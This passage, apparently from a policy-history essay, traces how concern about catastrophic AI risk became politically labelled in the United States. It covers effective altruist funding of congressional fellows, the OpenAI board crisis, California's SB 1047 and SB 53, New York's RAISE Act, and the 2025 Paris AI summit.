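Politico's Brendan Bordelon asked the same question about Congress. He reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists the hosts that Politico named. Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. The three were Democratic majority leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation. The Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

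The critics Politico cited feared that the network's focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would immediately constrain technology companies. They were repeating the present-harm argument, now with named people in named offices as evidence. Lazzaro went too far in calling the influence covert, since the programme had advertised for applicants and published its 2022 placements, including the one in Heinrich's office. Still, few people read a grant-maker's website, and a lobbyist or constituent who met a Senate aide had no obvious way of knowing who paid the aide's salary.

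A second Bordelon report, in December, was about RAND. According to VentureBeat's summary, RAND researchers did much to shape the requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI, and RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The report described Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott, both former White House officials, as well-known effective altruists. The best evidence of RAND's influence came from Matheny. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a coming executive action.

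Effective altruists were not the only outsiders paying for congressional staff. That December, Politico also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. But this story didn't link the funding to a named movement, and it never became as well known.

Other publications changed the description when they repeated Politico's report. Lazzaro wrote of an organisation "backed by Silicon Valley billionaires", and the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called it "left-wing billionaire-backed". The term "left-wing" gave readers something like a party cue, although the placements were the same and two of the senators were Republicans.

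The first response in Congress was bipartisan and focused on the quality of the evidence. In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for the government's new AI Safety Institute. They questioned how NIST was choosing research partners, and said that findings in AI safety were often self-referential and hadn't gone through enough outside criticism.

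Partisan versions came a few months later. When NIST hired Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, The Federalist called the appointment part of an "infiltration" of government by effective altruists and said that he gave human extinction a "50/50" chance. Christiano's published estimates, from April 2023, were alarming, but neither was a 50% chance of extinction. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI and a 20% chance that most people would die.

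Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was less hostile. By the time he wrote *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart, 2024), he had held about a dozen meetings with people loosely connected to the movement. He found that concern about extinction or a similar disaster motivated nearly all of them, and that only one knew about the constitutional problems with restricting AI. He called them a new interest group. Even this mild description works against them, because legislators discount an interest group's claims more than a scientist's warning.

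### The accelerationist response

Effective accelerationists had made their case mostly online since 2022. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of Silicon Valley's largest investors, gave it a wider audience in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He divided supporters of AI restrictions into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from regulation. The terms come from the history of Prohibition, when both groups gained from bans on selling alcohol. He compared the most committed believers in AI risk to a cult.

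*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October, within days of Politico's first report. In it, Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas included existential risk, but also tech ethics, trust and safety, and social responsibility.

That list put the two quarrelling groups of researchers on the same side. Andreessen saw both people who audit software for racial bias and people who fear extinction as obstacles to progress. The list also turned the factual question of how dangerous AI is into a question about whether a person likes technology and economic growth. Republicans who had never considered loss of control already had views on growth and regulation, so they could adopt this argument more easily than they could have adopted a technical rebuttal.

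In 2023 the accelerationists still had an audience mainly in the technology industry. They were looking for political allies but had not yet settled on a party. In December Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, announced that their firm would support candidates of either party who favoured its view of technology.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner was the former Open Philanthropy analyst who had joined CSET at its founding. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

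Three days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) compared the crisis with the fall of FTX about a year earlier and pointed to effective altruism as the link between the two companies. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The movement had until then looked like a source of advice and money, but it now seemed able to wreck one of the world's most valuable start-ups over a weekend, as accelerationists had been saying.

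The evidence for that reading was weak. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. But by then the story had spread, and Toner and McCauley had left the board.

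There is little sign that legislators used the crisis as an argument in the weeks that followed, and its effect on them was probably indirect. OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to put the company's mission before its profits, but when they removed its chief executive, they could not explain the decision to staff or investors. People who doubted that safety advocates should hold power over companies could now cite the crisis as an example.

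### Did a funded network manufacture a consensus?

The main criticism, which connects these episodes, is that a small, wealthy group made a speculative idea look like the settled view of experts by paying people to repeat it in universities, think tanks and government offices.

Critics are right about how concentrated the network was. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, Horizon, the Center for AI Safety and part of RAND's work, and people moved among these organisations and the White House. A senator could hear a warning from a fellow in her own office, read it in a CSET paper and hear it again from the president of RAND, and wrongly conclude that three independent sources agreed, even if everyone involved was honest. Open Philanthropy mostly chose people who already took the risk seriously, so it is not surprising if they still did after being hired.

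Even some of the evidence about expert opinion came from inside the network. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* credits the network with a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that human inability to control AI could end humanity. The respondents, however, were researchers from across the field, and effective altruists did not employ most of them. The larger 2023 survey likewise found that many specialists thought catastrophe unlikely but far from negligible. The answers varied too widely to be called a consensus, but critics are wrong to call the concern a fringe view.

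The defenders' best evidence is that Hinton and Bengio shared the concern. Both had secure reputations, did not need the movement's money, and lost some colleagues' respect by speaking out. Turing and Wiener had also raised versions of the worry long before anyone funded it. Politicians would probably have heard about catastrophic risk in 2023 even without effective altruism, because ChatGPT had made people ask where AI was heading, but they would have found fewer people in Washington with proposals ready.

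The defenders are right that Open Philanthropy published its large grants and the names of its 2022 fellows, which answers the charge of secrecy. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in the Washington Examiner to fellows working on policies in which their funders have an interest. The remedy would be a rule for every outside-funded fellow, including those paid by Google and Microsoft.

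According to Lazzaro, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's Open Philanthropy fellowships. The companies were also lobbying on taxes, antitrust and much else, so the ratio exaggerates their advantage on AI. Still, the fellows were not the only people in Washington paid by someone with a stake in the outcome. The fellows' placements prove that they had access, and Matheny's remarks are good evidence that RAND influenced the executive branch, but neither shows that a fellow changed a senator's mind about the risk of extinction.

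The last defence, that a claim's origin doesn't settle its truth, is logically correct. The probability that AI escapes human control might be the same if Open Philanthropy had never existed. But few legislators can check the technical arguments, so they have to decide whom to trust, and it's reasonable for them to ask who pays an adviser and how the adviser was chosen. The same scrutiny applies to Andreessen, whose firm owns shares in AI companies.

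By the end of 2023, many people in Washington had learned to ask which group anyone who warned of catastrophe belonged to, but they did not yet expect the answer to be a political party. Senators Young and Rounds were Republicans, Senators Heinrich and Blumenthal were Democrats, and critics of effective altruism included both socialists and admirers of Andreessen.

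## California's SB 1047 and the use of labels against a bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, less than three months after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Until then, American politicians could worry about catastrophic AI risk, or dismiss it, without voting on it. Wiener's bill brought the issue before the 120 legislators of the state where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. Many of the people who had argued over effective altruism in 2023 soon took sides on the bill.

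Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped write and promote it. They were the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth campaign on AI; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wants the public to share in AI's benefits. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the supporters' side using anonymous sources, credits Economic Security Project Action with the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford their own.

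### What the bill required

In its final form, SB 1047 covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. No publicly known model had reached this size when Wiener introduced the bill. The bill also applied to companies that spent $10 million modifying a model, as Andrews explains in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

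The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included the use of AI to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included crimes that an AI system commits largely by itself and that cause harm on that scale, and other harms of similar severity.

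The bill required developers to write a safety and security plan before training a model, protect the model against theft, and make sure they could shut it down completely. Before release, a developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not punish employees who warned the authorities about a danger.

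California's attorney general would enforce these rules in court, and the bill would give victims no new right to sue. If a violation caused death, injury or serious damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained on $100 million of computing power, the first fine could be as high as $10 million.

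The bill had been stricter when it started. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions, five in each chamber. The original had no minimum training cost, so critics could argue that it would reach small companies as computing became cheaper. Wiener had added the $100 million threshold by June. The most important changes came in August, after Anthropic and others sent detailed criticism:

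- A planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared. A nine-member board in an existing state agency took over some of its work.
- Developers no longer risked prosecution for perjury over false safety statements.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where earlier versions had demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Courts already use reasonable care as the standard in negligence cases.
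- The attorney general largely lost the power to seek penalties before any harm had happened.
- The $10 million threshold for modified models made it clear that a start-up adapting someone else's model cheaply would not become responsible for it.

Ari Kagan, co-founder of the AI toolmaker Momentum, had told legislators that the bill was needed to prevent an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. CalMatters (2024) reported that he thought losing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, but still wanted it to pass.

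### Who supported and opposed it

Scientists who had warned in 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction supported the bill. On August 7 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote to California's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. In September more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also sent letters of support.

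On August 26, Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, called the bill "a tough call" but said that California should probably pass it. According to Astral Codex Ten, supporters were delighted, because opponents had been presenting the bill as the work of Democrats who disliked progress, and Musk was plainly neither a Democrat nor opposed to progress. He had endorsed Donald Trump for president the previous month.

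Anthropic's position changed over the summer. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. On August 21 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added that the company was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning. He did not ask Newsom to sign, so calling Anthropic a straightforward supporter is an exaggeration.

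OpenAI opposed the bill, although at least one published table lists it as a supporter. The mistake may come from the former OpenAI employees who campaigned for the bill, or from the company's general statements in favour of regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He wanted Congress to set the rules for frontier models. According to CalMatters, Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law and probably would not have written the bill if Congress had passed one, but that Congress was paralysed.

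Meta, Google, the California Chamber of Commerce and the start-up incubator Y Combinator also opposed the bill. Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most aggressive public campaign against it. Critics had often said that large AI companies wanted regulation to crush smaller rivals, but the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google is good evidence against that explanation of SB 1047.

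The most politically important opponents were Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained on August 7 that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Researchers of present harms had made the same argument in 2023. On August 15 she and seven other California Democrats, including Ro Khanna, a prominent progressive whose district is in Silicon Valley, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" the next day. Democratic legislators in Sacramento therefore had no clear party cue, because Wiener supported the bill and Pelosi opposed it.

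### How each party voted

All four of the bill's sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Kohler and Klaus (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Wiener's office both described the bill as bipartisan, but the roll calls only weakly support that description.

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) gives each member's vote on August 28, when SB 1047 passed 48–16. The table divides those votes by party. For comparison, it includes AB 1840, a bill on home loans for undocumented immigrants that the Assembly passed the same day.

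| | Yes | No | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| SB 1047: Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| AB 1840: Democrats | 53 | 1 | 8 |
| AB 1840: Republicans | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Among members who voted, 87% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans supported SB 1047, a gap of 69 percentage points. The parties were further apart on AB 1840, an immigration bill, where the gap was 98 points. More than a third of Republicans did not vote on SB 1047. The two Republicans in favour were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. The seven Democrats against included Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley.

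Other published totals differ from the official one. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9 that evening, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives 49–15. Assembly members can add or change votes after the result is announced, and the journal records several such changes on other bills that day, so the early figures were probably accurate at the time.

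The Senate passed the original bill 32–1 on May 21, with seven senators not voting, and approved the amended version 30–9 on August 29, with one not voting. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the second vote as 29–9.

In May the Senate had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans. The vote of 32 to 1 is consistent with every Democrat voting yes, one Republican voting no and the other seven not voting. On August 8 Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil left the Democrats for the Republicans, making the balance 31 to nine. The second vote, 30 to 9, is consistent with 30 of the 31 Democrats voting yes and all nine Republicans voting no. The totals don't prove that the parties split this way, since a Republican's yes could have made up for an absent Democrat. But at most one Republican voted no in May, and unless most of the Republicans voted no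 in August, at least five Democrats must have done so.

Republicans therefore very probably moved against the bill between May and August, though most had previously not voted rather than supported it. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records a committee vote on May 16 in which five Democrats voted yes and both Republicans, including the party's Senate leader, Brian Jones, didn't vote. A California bill needs a majority of all seats in each chamber, so not voting hurts it as much as voting no. By August, Republicans were willing to oppose it on record.

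Between the two Senate votes, Wiener removed the new regulator, the perjury penalty and much of the attorney general's power, yet opposition grew. This is some evidence against the idea that a milder bill wins votes across party lines. But the growing campaign against the bill and national politics may also have influenced legislators. In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. The votes can't show which influence was strongest, but they suggest that who opposes a bill can matter more than its text.

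Voters had not divided in the same way. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, 28% of respondents supported the bill and 46% opposed it, but the question described a new state agency that would fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars. Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support in both parties, when a poll used neutral wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on.

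### Objections to the bill and labels for its supporters

The most serious technical objection concerned open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A developer can't monitor how people use an open model it has released or switch off their copies. Critics argued that a company facing penalties for other people's misuse would stop releasing open models, which would hurt the start-ups and universities that rely on them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", made this argument in Fortune on August 6, and Pelosi cited her.

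Wiener's amendments addressed part of this objection. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model became responsible for the new version. But removing a model's safeguards can cost much less than that, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against it. Supporters thought this was fair, because a company that publishes a dangerous model can't recall it. The bill might have ended open release of frontier models, depending on how courts interpreted "reasonable care", which nobody could know in advance.

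People disagreed about liability for a related reason. Opponents compared AI models to general-purpose tools, whose makers aren't normally held responsible when a criminal uses them. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, instead compared them to medicines, which companies must test before selling. Negligence law already applied to AI developers, so supporters said the bill mostly clarified an existing duty. Opponents replied that investors dislike uncertain duties, and that a start-up might grow past the thresholds. The objection about start-ups was weaker than the one about open models, since few start-ups can spend $100 million training a single model.

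Many opponents combined such objections with claims about who was behind the bill. In the summer of 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed AI regulation on an "illusion" of existential risk promoted by "delusional think-tanks". The policy analyst Dean Ball went further in the second half of August. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he called the Center for AI Safety "Effective Altruism-based" and said that it had drafted the bill "in all but name". He said effective altruists lived in a "doomer echo chamber" and accused Wiener of defending their position against nearly everyone else's.

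Some of his evidence was relevant to the bill. The Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that might have sold compliance services under SB 1047. Only after the website Pirate Wires reported his stake did he announce that he would give it up. Astral Codex Ten puts the value of the shares he gave away at about $20 million and treats the episode as proof of his integrity. A legislator could reasonably have wanted to know both about the conflict of interest and that Hendrycks had removed it.

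Ball also argued by association. He noted that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to the movement for more housing construction, which Wiener has long championed, and inferred that this relationship explained Wiener's views on AI. He also argued that the bill would gradually eliminate open models at the frontier, and called this unsurprising because many effective altruists consider such models a threat to life on Earth. Readers could then use the effective altruist label to interpret a disputed liability clause by the beliefs of its supporters. Someone persuaded by this would see Wiener's amendments as tactics, however much they changed the text.

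The label also described the coalition poorly. The actors' union, the women's organisation and one of the three sponsors were not effective altruist groups, and few would have called Musk a doomer funded by Open Philanthropy. Wiener used a label too. In Ball's account, he dismissed his critics as a few billionaire "accelerationists", although they included university researchers and members of his own party. By October, Astral Codex Ten was using "AI doomers" somewhat ironically for its own side, arguing that the fight had proved they were willing to oppose Big Tech.

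The labels probably did not decide any votes. Forty-six Assembly Democrats supported the bill after hearing them for months, while Pelosi and Lofgren cited innovation and present harms as their reasons for opposing it. The labels probably had more influence on people who already distrusted the bill, by giving them a reason to stop listening to its defenders.

The fight did move some of those defenders to the left. Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, and according to Ball, some of them dismissed catastrophic risk but supported the bill because they disliked AI. After the veto, Ball warned in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause" if its supporters allied with unions and campaigners against misinformation. Jacobin, which had attacked effective altruists earlier that year, now described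 the dispute as one between capitalism and humanity.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the Senate, which did not mention effective altruists or doomers, he accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and size and ignored how people would use them. A small, specialised model used in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous than a large one used for writing emails, and a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also worried about hindering innovation and said rules for such a young technology had to be adaptable.

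Supporters of the bill didn't believe Newsom's explanation. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody had wanted stricter rules for small models and that opponents had demanded the opposite. It suggests that Newsom was returning political favors, above all to the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to the campaign against recalling Newsom in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This would explain why Newsom listened to opponents, but the sources are anonymous supporters of the bill, and the account gives no evidence of a bargain. Newsom had also received appeals from Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress, which would have been enough to make an ambitious governor hesitate.

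In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier. It was built on an earlier model whose final training run cost under $6 million, according to DeepSeek. SB 1047 would not have covered the new model, which makes Newsom's objection to the bill's $100 million threshold look stronger than his critics allowed. But the AI law he signed later that year applies to models based on the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold as SB 1047 of 10^26 operations, so he can't have considered a size threshold unacceptable in itself.

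### The expert report, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Its leaders were Li, who had argued against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Supporters of the bill were suspicious, especially because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's AI company.

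The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, must have surprised opponents of SB 1047. It warned that powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm without proper safeguards. It recommended that developers publish their safety practices, that the state collect reports of dangerous incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and encourage independent evaluations. Senator Scott Wiener's office highlighted its finding that the companies' own reports described "concerning capability jumps" across several kinds of threat. One of the opponents' most respected allies had helped write the report, so they could not easily dismiss its conclusions as the work of doomers.

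Wiener turned the recommendations into SB 53, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

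| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as rewritten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Before release | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Publish a safety framework |
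| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 still addresses catastrophic risk by name, defining it as the danger that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. Supporters did not have to disguise their concern about losing control of AI to get a law passed.

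### Why the later laws succeeded

The labels were still in use in 2025 and were as hostile as before. In August, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would benefit it. But "doomer" was harder to attach to the people recommending the later proposals. Newsom could attribute SB 53 to a panel that he had chosen himself and that included a leading critic of SB 1047.

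SB 53's weaker requirements are a better explanation. The bill does not forbid companies from releasing dangerous models, and a company can usually comply by publishing the kind of safety plan that most leading developers already had. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as turning those developers' voluntary commitments into law. After the veto of SB 1047, Ball had suggested that legislators take up audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately, and SB 53 contains two of the three. In August 2025, by then a former White House adviser on AI, he praised its drafters for showing "respect for technical reality". He had called the supporters of SB 1047 doomers a year earlier, but his praise for SB 53 shows that he had objected at least partly to the earlier bill's contents.

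Industry's position also changed, though less than the outcome suggests. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright in September 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already met federal or European standards. After he signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta spoke fairly well of it, while Andreessen Horowitz and the main business associations remained critical. Since the companies were responding to a milder bill, their change of tone can't count as a separate cause of the outcome. They also had less to lose from the bill, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed that summer to follow a European code of practice with similar requirements.

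The vote on New York's RAISE Act complicates this explanation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. The Senate passed it 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for a stricter bill than the one most of their California counterparts had rejected.

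The most likely reason is that New York has fewer AI developers and had no public fight on the scale of California's. Few Republicans there had heard that opposing such bills was their party's position, and at the end of a session legislators often approve, with little debate, the bills their leaders bring to a vote. The industry's main effort came later, when companies lobbied Hochul and a political fund backed by AI investors campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress.

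In both states, the legislature accepted binding limits on dangerous models, but a Democratic governor rejected them. The requirements had to be weakened to get a governor's signature, and there is little sign that either legislature needed them weakened.

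## How the 2025 Paris summit changed the official language of AI risk

When Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, governments of very different kinds had already agreed that AI might cause a catastrophe. They had met the previous November at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and listed "unintended issues of control" as one possible source.

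Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part in the 2023 Bletchley summit, including the United States under a Democratic president, Britain under a Conservative prime minister, and China. The summit's declaration also covered bias, privacy and deceptive content, so the official meaning of "AI safety" included the concerns of both researchers focused on catastrophe and those focused on present harms, who had quarrelled that spring.

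### Biden's order and the Republican promise to repeal it

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry, to require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to share safety test results with the government. According to Defense One (2024), the order also led to guidance on how agencies use AI in decisions about government benefits, and to a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes.

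Members of Congress had meanwhile been working on AI across party lines. According to Jacobson and colleagues, bipartisan AI caucuses formed in the House in 2017 and in the Senate in 2019. In autumn 2023, Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed forums for senators, one of them partly on "doomsday scenarios". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly proposed licensing AI developers. None of these efforts produced a law on catastrophic risk.

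Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, blames Biden for the end of this cooperation. He argues in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that a 110-page order issued without Congress "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing momentum for legislation. The timing only partly supports him, because Schumer's forums continued into December and his group published a joint plan the following May. But Thierer is probably right that the order gave Republicans an easy target, since they could attack it without disowning any bill that members of their own party had helped write.

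Donald Trump began promising to cancel the order soon after Biden signed it. Delegates to the Republican convention adopted the promise as party policy on July 15, 2024, a week after a party committee approved the text, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024* (2024). In the platform's two sentences on the subject, quoted in Fortune (2024), Republicans complained that the order hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology", and promised AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Neither sentence mentions safety tests, weapons or loss of control.

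The complaint about left-wing ideas had more to do with the order's civil rights provisions and a wider argument about "woke AI". In February 2024 Google's Gemini had drawn historical figures with implausible races and sexes, because Google had tuned it to show diverse people. Conservatives took this as proof that technology companies were building their politics into their products. They already believed that "misinformation" was a pretext for censoring them online. Companies and governments often made teams with "safety" in their names responsible for offensive output and misinformation as well as dangerous capabilities, so a conservative could distrust the word without having an opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

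Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed one of his own that called for AI free from "ideological bias". The revocation removed both the rules on sharing test results and the rules on discrimination, so a Republican who wanted to keep only the first had no opportunity to vote for that.

### France's agenda

The Paris summit took place three weeks later, on February 10 and 11. France had named it the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment. *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares it with Bletchley, where the British had limited attendance to about 100 people. France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The main themes in Paris were innovation, culture, the environment and access to AI for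 poorer countries. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its AI industry.

Macron contrasted France's nuclear power with Trump's slogan for oil drilling, saying "here we just 'plug baby, plug!'" He described a European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. Caroli notes that Macron left out fundamental rights and safety, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

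France had chosen this direction before Trump's election. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who led the summit's governance group, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months before the summit. It must therefore have started around the middle of 2024. Safety frameworks were one item on its list, along with technical standards and ethics guidelines.

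People who worked on catastrophic risk still came to Paris, but they mostly attended side events. Yoshua Bengio had published the first *International AI Safety Report* about a week earlier and discussed it across the city. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Several companies had written the safety frameworks they promised at a smaller summit in Seoul in May 2024, but none presented one on the official stage, preferring to show new products.

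### Vance's speech

On the second day, Vice President JD Vance gave his first speech abroad since taking office. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", he began, and said his subject was opportunity. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the administration would avoid excessive regulation, that American systems would be free of ideological bias and censorship, and that AI would create jobs rather than replace workers (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

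Vance's case against safety rules was mainly about who asks for them. He said that the loudest demands for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market, and that governments should ask whether such rules help the public or the company. This was Marc Andreessen's "bootleggers" argument, which the largest companies had already weakened by opposing SB 1047. The question is fair to ask of a company, but it does not apply to Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton, who had no AI company to protect.

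Vance then turned to censorship. He mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, and promised that American AI would never restrict free speech. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for making companies police "so-called misinformation", and its privacy law for burdening small firms. The speech made safety rules, European bureaucracy and left-wing bias look like parts of one problem.

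The best-known line of Vance's speech, that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", came in a passage about power plants and chip factories. He acknowledged that AI could be dangerous, comparing it to a sabre that is harmful in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. He also promised to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile states. Near the end, he said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters".

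Vance never mentioned extinction, loss of human control, effective altruism or doomers, and he named neither Biden nor the Democratic Party. The Associated Press' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) still read his opening as a jab at the Biden administration and at Kamala Harris's London speech of November 2023. Republican officials could therefore learn from the speech that safety rules were a Democratic position, but it gave them no party cue on how likely a catastrophe was.

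Some Republicans didn't accept even the first lesson. Four months after the summit, most Republicans in New York's Senate voted for the strict original version of the RAISE Act.

### Who signed the Paris statement

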